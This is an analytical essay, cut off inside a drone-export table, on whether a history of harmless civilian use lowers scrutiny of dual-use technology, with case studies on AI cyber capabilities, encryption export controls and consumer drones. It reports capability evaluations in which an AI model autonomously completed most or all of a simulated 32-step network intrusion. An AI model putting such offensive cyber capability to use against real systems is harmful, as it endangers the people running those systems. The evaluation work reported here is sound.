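# Whether a benign deployment history lowers scrutiny of dangerous AI capabilities

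## The question, the terms and how each case is examined

A dual-use capability is one that can serve both harmless and seriously harmful ends. Some become familiar through civilian products well before officials or the makers take the dangerous uses seriously. By the time they do, the capability has customers, sellers and a record of harmless use, and regulators have to decide how much that record should count.

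Software security offers a current example. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic released Claude Code Security, a tool that scans a program for security flaws and proposes repairs for a human developer to approve. Finding a flaw is the first step in both repairing and exploiting it. Anthropic conceded in *Making frontier cybersecurity capabilities available to defenders* (2026) that the abilities it was selling to defenders could also help attackers. Similarly, OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that someone who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in code may intend to patch them or to exploit them, and that the wording of the request does not settle which.

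A benign deployment history is a period in which people used a capability widely for ordinary civilian purposes, with little or no known serious harm. It is easy to run together three questions about such histories:

- Do regulators, developers and the public examine a dangerous capability less closely because its past is harmless?
- Is a harmless past good evidence that the capability is safe?
- Should tests and legal limits for AI ignore what a system is for, and go only by what it can do?

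The answers can differ. Officials may rightly scrutinize kitchen knives less because of their long history of domestic use. They may also relax scrutiny of a capability whose record proves very little because nobody with both the skill and the motive to abuse it had yet tried. A regulator who gives no weight to a maker's stated purpose can still treat years of closely monitored use as evidence.

### Purpose, capability and user

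"Dual-use" has several established meanings. In US export law, it describes items with both civil applications and military, terrorist or mass-destruction ones, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *"Dual use" and other types of items subject to the EAR* (Export Administration Regulations). In research ethics, it more often describes work that promises large benefits and carries large risks, whether or not the military is involved. The loosest meaning covers anything usable for good or ill. Grinbaum and Adomaitis (2023), in *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models*, object that this includes kitchen knives, although it would be strange to hold the manufacturer responsible for a stabbing. One remedy they consider is to require a demonstrable potential for large-scale harm. The definition above uses the word "seriously" for the same purpose.

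Scrutiny means the testing, licensing, screening, monitoring or legal limits that a capability faces. Examples include a company checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences and a government requiring an export licence.

Intended use is what the maker says a product is for. *Article 3* of the EU's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, calls this "intended purpose" and bases it on the provider's instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. Capability is what a system can do in the hands of a determined user, whatever its maker built or sold it for. The Act also defines a concept between the two, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which is use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour.

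An AI model's capabilities can differ greatly from its intended use. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the general-purpose model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of severe vulnerabilities by the time Anthropic announced it in April 2026, including some in every major operating system and web browser. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not explicitly train the model for these skills, which followed from general gains in coding, reasoning and autonomy. An inspector who read only a statement of the model's purpose would have learned little about them. The same problem arises with general-purpose AI agents, because their intended use is so broad that it rules out almost nothing. The industry uses this term for AI systems that carry out many kinds of multi-step task with software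 tools and have no one fixed function.

A rule can nonetheless include a purpose exemption, which excuses an item or activity from scrutiny because of its stated purpose or market. The AI Act, for instance, does not apply to AI developed and put into service solely for scientific research (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline*). Grandfathering exempts what is already in use from a rule that applies to anything new. Under trusted access, a provider gives vetted users a capability that it withholds from the public. Anthropic has run a three-tier scheme of this kind since October 2026, in which security professionals apply for the tier that suits their work.

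### How a capability evaluation works

A capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can perform a dangerous task or materially help someone perform it. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, describes the usual practice. Testers and subject experts first write down how a harm could come about, who would attempt it and where that person would get stuck. They then build tasks, some of which test a single sticking point, such as whether a model can guide a novice through laboratory work, while others simulate a long stretch of the attack.

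Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do, using tools, prompting or further training. Without it, a low score is hard to interpret, because the model may have failed for lack of time or equipment, or may have refused a request it could have carried out.

Finally, the testers compare the result with a capability threshold, a level of measured ability at which extra safeguards, review or limits on release apply. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience* describes one such threshold without mentioning what the model is for. It covers models that can either develop working attacks on well-defended systems through previously unknown flaws or meaningfully help with complex, stealthy intrusions into companies or industrial sites.

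The UK government's AI Security Institute followed most of these steps when it tested Mythos Preview. The threat was an attack on a company's network. For the task, the institute built a simulated network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over, which it estimates would take a human about 20 hours. Testers directed the model to attack, gave it network access and let it use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed an average of 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

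The simulation had no active defenders and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms. The institute therefore could not tell whether Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended target, which is the first part of OpenAI's threshold. The result may also understate the model's ability, because its performance was still improving when the token budget ran out. Mythos Preview failed a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but a later version solved it in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*. A failed test is therefore evidence only about the model version and token budget tested.

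A high score alone does not establish danger either. Many decisions depend on marginal risk, the risk a new system adds beyond what existing tools already make possible. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, says that an impressive skill becomes a dangerous capability when it materially weakens some constraint on a credible path to harm. The guide recommends that evaluators specify the harmful outcome; the actor and what that actor already has; the bottleneck the model removes; the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise; the physical and human obstacles that remain; and any help the same skill gives defenders.

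Two biology studies show why the obstacles belong on the list. In one, cited by CSIS, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. The other, a trial with 153 participants using models from mid-2025, found no significant effect on whether people completed the multi-stage laboratory work.

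### How a harmless past could lower scrutiny

There are at least four routes by which a benign deployment history could reduce scrutiny, and they call for different evidence.

A benign history could lower scrutiny most visibly through the text of the law, because legislators who know a technology mainly through its civilian uses may write exemptions for those uses. In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act so that whether a component has a "safety function" depends on the purpose its provider gives it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) does not treat systems intended only for such things as convenience or performance optimisation as having a safety function, although a component whose failure endangers people still counts as a safety component.

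Grandfathering rewards a deployment history more directly, because a system qualifies by already being on the market. Under the same regulation, a provider that has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk AI system before the relevant duties begin may keep selling that type and model without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, which prints the old and new wording, shows that legislators replaced the fixed cut-off of 2 August 2026 with the date the duties begin, so postponing the duties also gave providers longer to qualify. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. In a passage reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, legislators justified the original exemption by legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity of use, and did not claim that the older systems had proved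 safe.

A second route is resistance from industries and users. People who rely on a capability have something to lose if it is controlled, and they tend to be better organised than the people a future misuse might hurt. On 12 June 2026 the White House directed that no foreign national should use two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic switched them off for everybody in response. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reported that frustration spread through the cybersecurity and technology industries. The government later lifted the controls, but the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's advanced Mythos and Fable models* links that decision to safeguards the company had added. The customers' anger shows that they had a motive to resist, but not that resistance influenced the government.

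Officials and developers may also infer that a capability is probably safe because it has been in use and nothing terrible has happened. Respectable versions of this inference are part of current practice. A developer may compare a new model with an older one that it previously judged safe to release, and treat the new model's risk as acceptable if it scores consistently lower on the relevant tests. The Frontier Model Forum lists this as a common method. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI likewise has a category of "similarly safe or safer" models, which have a lighter publication duty, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. A speaker in *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, said that a company that demonstrates the safety of its largest model and protects its smaller ones in a similar way has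 few specific things left to do for the smaller ones.

These comparisons are sound only if somebody tested the earlier model and the new one is no more capable in the respect that matters. A reassuring finding can quickly stop applying to newer models. In March 2026 Anthropic's researchers wrote, correctly, that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. In one experiment it had turned known browser flaws into working attacks twice in several hundred attempts. About a month after that statement, Carlini and colleagues reported 181 successes when they repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview. The AI Security Institute estimated in February 2026 that the length of cyber task that leading models could complete reliably was doubling every 4.7 months, and newer models have since exceeded that trend.

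The remaining route involves no inference. Familiarity may dull people's sense of risk, so that nobody asks for evidence. Coding assistants are a plausible case. OpenAI describes a move from models that completed a few lines in an editor to models that work on their own for hours or even days. A manager who grew comfortable with the earlier models may carry that comfort over to their successors. This is a claim about psychology, and a plausible example is not evidence for it.

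### The rival explanation

Oversight may be weak for reasons unrelated to deployment history. If control is costly or the danger is small, a sensible regulator would hold back even from a brand-new technology. EU legislators postponed the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI tied to certain regulated products. The amending regulation attributes the delay to late technical standards, national authorities not yet in place and higher implementation costs, none of which is a history of safe use. The danger may also be limited by physical barriers. CSIS observes that an AI model may explain uranium enrichment but cannot supply centrifuges or fissile material. An official may worry little about a chatbot's knowledge of nuclear physics because of those barriers, rather than because of the chatbot's record so far.

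However, the drawbacks of control are only partly a rival explanation to benign deployment. Some exist from a product's first day, such as the difficulty of telling a defender's request from an attacker's. Others are an effect of benign deployment. They grow as firms build their work around a tool and would be harmed by its withdrawal, and they add to resistance from industries and users.

The case that a benign history lowered scrutiny is stronger when two capabilities were similarly dangerous and similarly costly to control at first, but were treated differently, and only one had a long history of civilian use. It is also stronger when scrutiny stayed low after tests revealed the danger. Such clear comparisons are rare, so much of the analysis depends on the order of events and the reasons officials gave at the time.

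### Five questions for each case

Encryption, drones, gene synthesis and AI differ in almost every technical respect. Asking the same five questions of each makes them comparable.

1. Which use came first? If the military use preceded the civilian one, a harmless past cannot explain how the rules began, though it may explain why governments relaxed them.
2. Did the rule turn on purpose, capability or user? The AI Act's research exemption turns on purpose. Its definition of a general-purpose AI model turns on what the model can do, "regardless of the way the model is placed on the market", apart from models still in research or prototyping. The White House directive of June 2026 turned on the user's nationality.
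3. What changed the level of scrutiny? Candidates include an attack, a test result, a court ruling, commercial pressure and a change of government. If scrutiny fell because safeguards improved, the benign history may have contributed nothing.
4. What harm followed? The answer has to separate harm that people actually suffered from harm that a test or an expert showed to be possible. It also has to allow for harm that nobody detected.
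5. Was the lower scrutiny justified? This depends on what officials knew, or could have found out at reasonable cost, when they made the decision. A lax rule that happened to precede no disaster may still have been a bad bet, and a disaster does not prove that the earlier decision was careless.

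## Encryption: from controlled munition to everyday software

Encryption took the opposite path from most dual-use technologies. Armies, diplomats and spies relied on it long before consumers did, and the United States controlled its export as it did that of weapons. The government then relaxed those rules over about two decades while civilian use grew. A benign history of civilian use could therefore explain only why the rules were later relaxed.

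An encryption program scrambles a message using a secret number called a key. Anyone with the key can easily unscramble the message. Anyone else can try every possible key, which is called a brute-force attack. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the work. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many. If the key is long enough and the cipher has no other flaw, no computer can finish the search. The same program can protect a bank transfer or a drug smuggler's orders. Governments feared that as encryption spread, intelligence agencies would no longer be able to read the foreign communications they intercepted, and police would no longer understand the telephone calls they tapped.

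The National Security Agency (NSA) is the main US agency that intercepts communications. According to *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a report by an expert committee of the National Research Council, cryptography was largely the NSA's domain until the 1970s, and the civilian market was small. In 1977 the government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher with a 56-bit key, and also recommended it to businesses. By 1986 the NSA had certified more than 400 products that used it.

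### Export licences and their exceptions

Americans could use any encryption within the United States, but before 1983 a company needed a separate State Department licence for each export. This was because encryption was on the Munitions List, the register of items that the government considers "inherently military in character". A product's end use did not affect whether it was listed. The department had no deadline for a decision and could refuse on grounds as broad as the national interest, and no court could review the refusal.

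The National Research Council committee identified two aims behind these controls. Officials wanted to delay the spread of strong encryption, though they accepted that they would lose ground in the long run. They also wanted to see and influence what companies were building.

Exceptions multiplied during the 1980s and early 1990s, some based on a product's purpose, others on its user or capability. Products meant only for banking or money transactions could use encryption of any strength. The committee thought this sensible, because the financial system needed strong protection and banks were the main customers for encryption at the time. Foreign subsidiaries of US firms could generally get licences for strong encryption as well, an exception based on the user, as in the later June 2026 order on Anthropic's models. Under a 1992 agreement with an industry association, mass-market programs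 that used either of two named ciphers could move to the Commerce Department's lighter regime if their keys were no longer than 40 bits.

The committee could find no analytical basis for the 40-bit limit and suspected it was a political compromise. The limit soon looked untenable, because foreign customers of American software were getting protection that an amateur could break. In the summer of 1995 Damien Doligez, of the French research institute INRIA, found a 40-bit key in eight days with about 120 workstations and a few parallel computers. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did the same in eight days on a single $83,000 graphics computer.

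The committee thought that export controls had slowed the use of encryption worldwide, since US products dominated the software market and few foreign companies built encryption into general-purpose programs. However, the major powers made their own ciphers, and the committee estimated that probably hundreds of thousands of people could download encryption software. Some of the controls' apparent success was also due to indifference, since few Americans used encryption even though the export rules didn't prevent them from doing so.

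The committee recommended that the government gradually relax export controls but not eliminate them, and that no law ban any form of encryption within the United States, according to *NRC Cryptography Report*, posted by Gilmore (1996).

### The transfer of 1996 and the liberalisation of 2000

In return for looser rules, the Clinton administration wanted officials to be able to read encrypted messages. In 1993 it had proposed the Clipper chip, a device for encrypting telephone calls. Government agencies would hold the keys and release them to investigators who had a court order. The chip sold poorly. *U.S. Security Policy* (Riebe, Kühn and colleagues, 2022) puts total sales and installations at roughly 10,000 to 15,000, most of them bought by the government. The idea survived as "key recovery", in which someone other than the user keeps the means to unlock the data.

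On 15 November 1996 President Clinton ordered encryption products moved from the Munitions List to the Commerce Control List, which covers dual-use goods. Only products specifically designed or adapted for military use stayed on the Munitions List. In the White House's *Encryption Export Policy* (1996), he cited the increasingly widespread use of encryption to protect privacy "in nonmilitary contexts", the value of the market to the US economy, and his judgement that Commerce Department controls would protect national security well enough. This is unusually direct evidence that civilian use lowered scrutiny, because the person who made the decision named it as a reason.

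The transfer itself did little to loosen export controls, though. Commerce normally had to consider whether foreign buyers could get a comparable product elsewhere. Clinton (1996), in *Executive Order 13026*, removed that duty for encryption and gave the Justice Department a vote in the body that reviewed disputed licences. The Bureau of Export Administration's detailed rule, *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996), issued on 30 December, still required a licence for every destination except Canada unless a product qualified for an exception. Mass-market software with 40-bit keys could qualify after a one-time review, as could stronger products with key recovery. A company could export 56-bit products without key recovery for two years if it committed to building or marketing key recovery and met agreed milestones, which officials checked every six months. The civil-liberties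 group CDT complained in *President Takes First Steps Towards Clipper 3.1.1* (1996) that international communications would remain vulnerable because the dominant US manufacturers still had to follow the export rules.

Over the next two years the administration gradually gave up these conditions. In May 1997 it allowed home-banking software with keys of any length. In 1998 it extended similar treatment to health and other sectors and dropped the key-recovery commitment for 56-bit products. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption*, a report on the controls in 1998, lists 1,753 licence applications for that fiscal year, of which officials approved 1,575, denied 13 and returned the rest without action. The low refusal rate may understate the controls' effect, because companies had little reason to apply where they expected a refusal. One firm told the National Research Council committee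 that it had stripped all cryptography from a product because it expected export hurdles.

The United States greatly loosened its encryption export rules on 14 January 2000. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000) allowed companies to export encryption with keys of any length to any non-government customer after a technical review. Companies could also export "retail" products to foreign governments. Exports to the seven countries that the United States designated as supporters of terrorism remained banned. Programmers could publish open-source encryption code on the internet without review if they notified the bureau.

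The rule also had a grandfathering clause, under which a product that officials had already approved generally needed no new review for sale to non-government customers. Its maker could even lengthen the keys without a new review by certifying that nothing else about the cryptography had changed. Longer keys make a product harder to break by brute force, so waiving this review made sense only because officials no longer treated strength as the main danger in commercial sales.

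### How the mass-market test works

At first the "mass-market" category covered only products with keys of up to 64 bits. The governments that coordinate their export controls through the Wassenaar Arrangement then agreed to remove the limit, and the United States followed. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions and Clarifications to Encryption Controls in the Export Administration Regulations* (2002) allowed the export of mass-market products with longer keys to most destinations without a licence, after a 30-day review.

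Officials decide whether a product counts as mass-market mainly by looking at how it is sold. *Mass market*, the Bureau of Industry and Security's guidance for exporters, explains that some products can move out of the stricter category "based on the way they are sold". Officials consider the quantity sold, the price, the skill a user needs, the sales channels, the typical customer and whether the supplier turns certain buyers away. The regulation, in a copy CustomsMobile last checked in August 2026, still requires applicants to describe how and to whom they market the product, including details such as cost and sales volume.

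Suppose two programs use the same cipher with 256-bit keys. One company sells its program to anyone online, while the other tailors its version for a handful of corporate clients. Only the first program is likely to qualify for the looser export controls on mass-market software, even though an intelligence agency would find both equally hard to break and far more criminals will own the first.

Some parts of the test do concern the product itself. The retail criteria of 2000 required that users could not easily change the cryptography and that the product worked without substantial support from the supplier. Today's mass-market category excludes network infrastructure and digital forensics tools, however widely they sell. These conditions keep specialist equipment under closer control, but none of them disqualifies a product because its encryption is too strong.

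Sales matter to export control for two reasons. A company cannot report the final user of a program that shops sell to millions of people, as Widescreen Review pointed out when the White House announced the policy in 1999. Refusing one export licence also achieves almost nothing if a hostile buyer can pick up a copy anywhere. Wide availability is therefore evidence that control would fail, but not that the product is harmless. The same distinction matters for the US chip rule that treats gaming products separately.

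This reasoning is somewhat circular. Products became widely available partly because earlier exceptions had let companies sell them, so a regulator who permits early sales helps create the argument against controlling later ones. In the case of encryption, this circularity did limited harm because people could also get the software from foreign suppliers or the internet. It would do more harm where one country's companies were the only source.

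Scrutiny continued to fall after 2002, although the encryption in the affected products had not become weaker. In 2010 the Bureau of Industry and Security ended the 30-day wait for products of lesser national security concern. In 2021 it stopped requiring annual self-classification reports for most mass-market products, according to the law firm Wiley's *Commerce Eases Encryption Export Controls, Reporting Requirements*.

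### Why control gave way

Civilian demand is the best documented cause. Clinton cited it in 1996, and the White House's *Administration Announces New Approach to Encryption* (1999) again cited growing demand in the global marketplace. But demand grew throughout the decade, so it explains the direction of policy better than the timing.

The evidence on foreign competition is contradictory. Software companies argued that the rules were driving their customers to foreign rivals. In its report on 1998, the Bureau of Export Administration counted 656 encryption products from 29 foreign countries and 963 American ones, but it doubted that the rivals were a serious threat because American products were generally better and dominated the market. James Lewis, whom the Commerce Department listed as its contact for both the 1996 and 2000 rules, later argued in a piece for CEPA, a think tank, that foreign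 companies were displacing US software makers until the restrictions ended. He offers no figures, and the bureau was defending its own policy. Companies clearly feared losing sales, but it is uncertain how many they lost.

The government also faced lawsuits over its export rules. In 1994 officials had ruled that a cryptography textbook containing complete programs was freely exportable, but that a diskette with the same programs needed a licence as a "defense article". The engineer Philip Karn, who had obtained the rulings to test the regulations, challenged them in court. In a separate case, brought by the mathematician Daniel Bernstein, a federal appeals court held in May 1999 that licensing the export of encryption source code violated the right to free speech. The government asked for a rehearing in June and announced its new policy in September. The court later withdrew the ruling to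 rehear the case, so it never became settled law. The litigation may well explain why the 2000 rule treated published source code generously. It explains less well why the government relaxed controls on finished commercial products, which were not at issue in Bernstein's case.

Copying was a more basic problem, because people can send software abroad without going through customs. Under the 1996 rules, posting encryption code on an internet site that foreigners could reach counted as an export unless the publisher took precautions to keep them from getting it. By 2000, officials had conceded that posting open-source code for anyone to download was not knowingly exporting it to a banned country.

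The reversal still surprised contemporaries. As late as July 1999, Attorney General Janet Reno had warned Congress about criminals' use of commercial encryption. In *Decoding the Crypto Policy Change*, McCullagh (1999) doubted that a coming House vote to relax the rules could explain the reversal, because supporters of control could have blocked the bill in the Senate and Clinton had threatened a veto. He considered Vice President Gore's presidential ambitions, and then a bill that the White House had sent to Congress with the new policy. One section of that bill would have let prosecutors use decrypted evidence without revealing how they decrypted it.

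That points to another possible explanation, which is that the government expected to read messages by other means. Riebe and colleagues argue that the United States loosened export rules for mass communication services while finding ways to exploit the same services. Documents that Edward Snowden disclosed in 2013 revealed that an NSA programme called BULLRUN broke or undermined encryption, in part by influencing international standards. A related project spent about $250 million a year to get manufacturers to put weaknesses into their products. Riebe and colleagues' argument is plausible, but it rests mainly on the timing of the two policies, and they produce no record of officials trading one for the other. Much of this surveillance also began after the September 2001 attacks, which nobody drafting the rules in 1999 could have anticipated.

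Demand and copying probably mattered most, because together they made the controls steadily more expensive and less effective, whatever the courts did. The court case and the politics of 1999 more likely explain why the government gave way that year rather than two years later.

### Whether the relaxation was right

When the new policy came out, Reno said it "will mean that more terrorists and criminals will use encryption", according to Widescreen Review. She was almost certainly right. Encryption has hidden evidence from investigators, and some of the resulting harm will never be counted because nobody learned what the messages contained.

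However, the decision to relax export controls should be judged by the harm those controls could have prevented. They did not restrict the sale or use of encryption inside the United States, and they could not stop a foreign criminal from downloading a free program. They might have kept strong encryption out of the default settings of popular software for some years longer, which would have helped the police catch careless criminals. Losing that help is a real loss to the police, but it is much smaller than the total harm involving encryption.

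But the controls hurt lawful users. The National Research Council committee heard that intruders had broken into a multinational company's office in China and apparently copied paper documents and computer files. Encryption would have limited the damage, but export restrictions had hampered its use there because the office belonged to a Chinese company. The restrictions also impeded products whose purpose was not secrecy. Kerberos, a program that verifies users' identities, included a small amount of encryption code, and most sites that distributed it removed all of that code to avoid breaking the rules.

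Export-grade encryption kept weakening security long after the rules changed. Products exported as 40-bit mass-market software could use public keys of no more than 512 bits to set up a connection. Developers built support for these weak keys into browsers and web servers, and much of it remained in 2015, when researchers disclosed the FREAK and Logjam attacks. An attacker positioned between a browser and a website could make them fall back on an export-grade key, break it and read the traffic. About 8 percent of the million most popular web domains were initially vulnerable to Logjam. Many of the people exposed were Americans, whose encryption the export rules were never meant to weaken.

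Officials were right to relax export controls on encryption, and they had enough information to know it at the time. By 1996 a student had broken encryption of the strength they were willing to let companies export freely, and their own expert advisers had recommended relaxing the controls gradually. Deliberately weakened encryption exposed everyone who used it, while the most capable adversaries had alternatives. Officials also kept some control over exports of specialist products to foreign governments, where it was more likely to be useful.

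Lower scrutiny of encryption was justified because the technology protected its users, substitutes were easy to get, and controls fell mainly on lawful customers. The justification did not depend on a clean record, since encryption had concealed hostile communications throughout its history and officials expected it to go on doing so. Without those three facts, millions of harmless sales would not have been enough. A regulator who cites encryption as a precedent has to show that the same facts hold for the new technology.

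### Lawful access in 2025 and 2026

Most of the dispute has since moved from exports to whether companies must be able to unlock their customers' data for the police. In 2020 members of the US Congress proposed the Lawful Access to Encrypted Data Act, which would have banned large providers from offering encryption that law enforcement could not get through. The bill did not become law in that Congress.

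In February 2025, Apple stopped offering new British users its strongest encryption for online backups, after reports that the British government had secretly ordered it to provide access to data protected this way. In August, the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, said Britain had agreed to drop the demand, which could have exposed Americans' data. In October, the press reported a new order limited to British users.

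The European Commission's June 2025 plan for police access to data scheduled a technology roadmap on encryption for 2026, to find ways to allow lawful access without weakening cybersecurity. In November 2025, EU governments retreated from a proposal for compulsory scanning of private messages, leaving it out of their negotiating position on child sexual abuse material.

Many security specialists doubt that the Commission can achieve its aim, because any built-in means of access is also a target for intruders. They can point to Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that came to light in 2024. The hackers broke into US telephone companies and reached systems used for court-ordered wiretaps. That December, US officials responded by advising people to use encrypted messaging.

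## Consumer drones: from hobby aircraft to weapon

Small drones mostly passed from civilians to armies, the reverse of encryption. Armed forces had flown large unmanned aircraft for decades, but the quadcopters that soldiers now turn into weapons are more closely related to hobbyists' radio-controlled models. Governments gave those models little attention, and the light rules for them still applied when shops began selling drones with cameras and satellite navigation.

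Sales then grew quickly. Americans flew about 200,000 small drones as model aircraft in 2014, according to the Federal Aviation Administration's *Registration and Marking Requirements for Small Unmanned Aircraft* (2015). The agency expected people to buy 1.6 million more in 2015, about half of them in the last three months of the year. Businesses were also using drones to photograph property, inspect structures and look after crops.

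### An exemption for hobbyists

For decades the FAA only advised hobbyists. In 1981 it published voluntary standards for flying below 400 feet, avoiding populated areas and giving way to full-size aircraft. In 2007 it announced mandatory rules for commercial drones but kept the hobby standards voluntary. The FAA's *Interpretation of the Special Rule for Model Aircraft* (2014) later explained that the agency had based its oversight on the risk of these flights.

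Congress turned this restraint into a prohibition. Section 336 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act, which President Obama signed on 14 February 2012, barred the agency from making any rule about a model aircraft that met five conditions:

- The owner flew it strictly for hobby or recreation.
- The owner followed the safety guidelines of a nationwide hobby organisation.
- It weighed no more than 55 pounds (25 kg), unless such an organisation had certified it.
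- It gave way to manned aircraft.
- The owner warned the airport before flying within five miles of it.

The law also defined a model aircraft as one that its operator keeps in sight. The FAA could still punish anyone who endangered other aircraft.

The hobbyists' main association, the Academy of Model Aeronautics (AMA), had campaigned for this protection for four years, according to its *President Signs FAA Bill Includes Protection for Model Aviation* (2012). In the association's magazine, *Model Aviation* (2012), its president gave much of the credit to more than 90,000 letters that members had sent to Congress. Lobbyists tend to exaggerate their influence, but the letters do suggest that the hobbyists' good safety record, though a respectable argument, was not enough by itself.

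The section 336 exemption depended on recreational purpose, so two identical flights could have different legal status even though they posed the same risk to other aircraft. In its 2014 interpretation, the FAA gave the example of flying over a field to see whether the crops needed water, which was recreation if the owner grew them for personal enjoyment but not if they belonged to a commercial farm. Someone could photograph a house for fun, but an estate agent who put the pictures in a sales listing fell outside the exemption.

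More importantly, because the definition was based on purpose, the safety record of older model aircraft helped to protect new products. Ready-to-fly drones counted as models, just as home-built aircraft did, if people flew them for fun and in sight. When the FAA proposed registration in 2015, many AMA members objected that they had "an impeccable 80-year track record of operating safely". But most of that record came from people who built their own aircraft, flew them in sight and often belonged to clubs. Some hobbyists told the FAA that the trouble came from ready-to-fly drones, which a beginner could take out of the box and send beyond view.

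### Registration by weight

The FAA received 238 reports of potentially unsafe drone flights in 2014, and the rate more than doubled during 2015. Pilots saw drones near major airports, and the US Forest Service counted 13 wildfires that year in which suspected drones had interfered with firefighting aircraft, up from four the year before. In December 2015 the FAA required owners to register any drone weighing more than 0.55 pounds (250 grams) and less than 55 pounds before flying it outdoors. Hobbyists who already owned one were not exempt, but they had until 19 February 2016 to register.

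The 250-gram limit came from a task force of hobbyists, manufacturers, retailers and representatives of manned aviation. They calculated how much energy a drone would have after falling from 500 feet, and compared it with research on how hard a piece of debris has to hit someone to kill them. They then estimated how often drones fail and how likely a falling drone was to hit an unprotected person in a crowded city. For drones of 250 grams or less, they predicted fewer than one death on the ground per 20 million flight hours. They left out collisions with aircraft because they had too little data.

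A drone's weight includes whatever it is carrying and does not depend on the owner's intentions. The Toy Industry Association favoured using weight for this reason. It urged the FAA not to define a "toy" by its price, marketing or place of sale, and called weight "the most risk-related and measurable variable". This approach is nearly the opposite of the mass-market test for encryption, which is based on sales.

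However, the task force had calculated the danger of an accident, not of an attack. Some commenters had suggested registering drones according to what they could do, including whether they could drop a load automatically. The task force considered payload and equipment but chose weight because owners would find it easy to understand. The FAA agreed that combining weight with other factors would cause confusion. Weight was a sensible criterion for a register meant to educate beginners and trace the owners of crashed drones. But although the weight limit applied regardless of a drone's purpose, it did not measure how useful the drone would be as a weapon.

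### Taylor v. Huerta and the end of the exemption

John Taylor, a hobbyist in the Washington area, challenged the registration rule in court. About 760,000 hobbyists had registered by the time a federal appeals court ruled on 19 May 2017, according to *That Won't Fly* by the law firm Kelley Drye.

The FAA argued that federal law had always required owners to register aircraft, and that the agency had chosen not to enforce this against hobbyists. Judge Kavanaugh (2017), in *John Taylor v. Michael Huerta*, disagreed. He wrote that the agency had never before applied the registration law to model aircraft, and that the new rule imposed duties "on people who previously had no obligation to engage with the FAA". Because section 336 prohibited any such rule, the court struck it down for model aircraft. Kavanaugh accepted that registration might improve safety, but said that only Congress could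 change the statute. Years of leniency had therefore made scrutiny harder to restore, because they gave Congress a policy to write into law and later undermined the FAA's claim that registration was not a new requirement.

Congress restored registration before the end of 2017, in the annual defence act. Taylor had also challenged the FAA's 2016 operating rules for small drones, which generally required people to fly in daylight or twilight and keep the aircraft in sight. Judge Garland rejected that challenge on 6 July 2018 in *John A. Taylor v. Federal Aviation Administration*. He held that a model aircraft lost the protection of section 336 if it failed any of the five conditions, so the FAA could regulate many hobbyists even before Congress changed the law again.

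On 5 October 2018 Congress repealed section 336. Its replacement, *Exception for limited recreational operations of unmanned aircraft* in the U.S. Code, still lets hobbyists fly without a pilot's certificate. But they must register their aircraft, pass a safety test, get permission to fly in controlled airspace near airports and generally stay below 400 feet elsewhere. The FAA may also apply general rules on registration and remote identification to them.

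Remote identification requires a drone to broadcast its identity, its position, and the location of its control station or take-off point. The FAA's *RemoteID Executive Summary* (2020) compares it to a "digital license plate". The FAA's *Remote Identification of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021) applied the operating requirements to both recreational and commercial flights. According to the FAA (2024), manufacturers had to comply by September 2022 and most operators by September 2023, although until 16 March 2024 the agency was lenient with operators who could not comply.

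The FAA's stated reasons for this rule included air safety, national security and law enforcement. The rule helps officials identify people who aren't complying, but it cannot make an attacker broadcast accurate information. The production requirements also exempt home-built drones. Because the FAA tied remote identification to registration, a hobbyist's drone weighing 250 grams or less generally needs neither. The task force had agreed on that weight for registration only, and had asked the FAA not to use it for operating restrictions unless safety required it.

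### Export limits built around larger aircraft

Export law dealt with what a drone could do abroad, unlike aviation law, which covered how people flew drones at home. Most of the export limits come from two international arrangements. The Missile Technology Control Regime, through which governments coordinate controls on missiles and on drones that could do a similar job, puts drones that can carry at least 500 kg for at least 300 km in its strictest category (Bureau of Industry and Security, *Change to the License Review Policy for Unmanned Aerial Systems*). The Wassenaar Arrangement sets limits based on endurance, or how long a drone can stay in the air.

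Suppose a 1 kg camera drone flies for 25 minutes at 50 km/h, covering about 21 km. The table compares it with the limits that applied in January 2026 (Federal Register, 2026).

| What the limit measures | Controlled if the drone | The camera drone |
|---|---|---|
| Payload and range | Carries 500 kg or more for 300 km or more | Weighs 1 kg in total and covers 21 km |
| Range alone | Flies 300 km or more with any payload | Covers 21 km |
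| Spraying | Has a spraying system that holds more than 20 litres | Has no sprayer |
| Endurance | Flies for an hour or more | Flies for 25 minutes |
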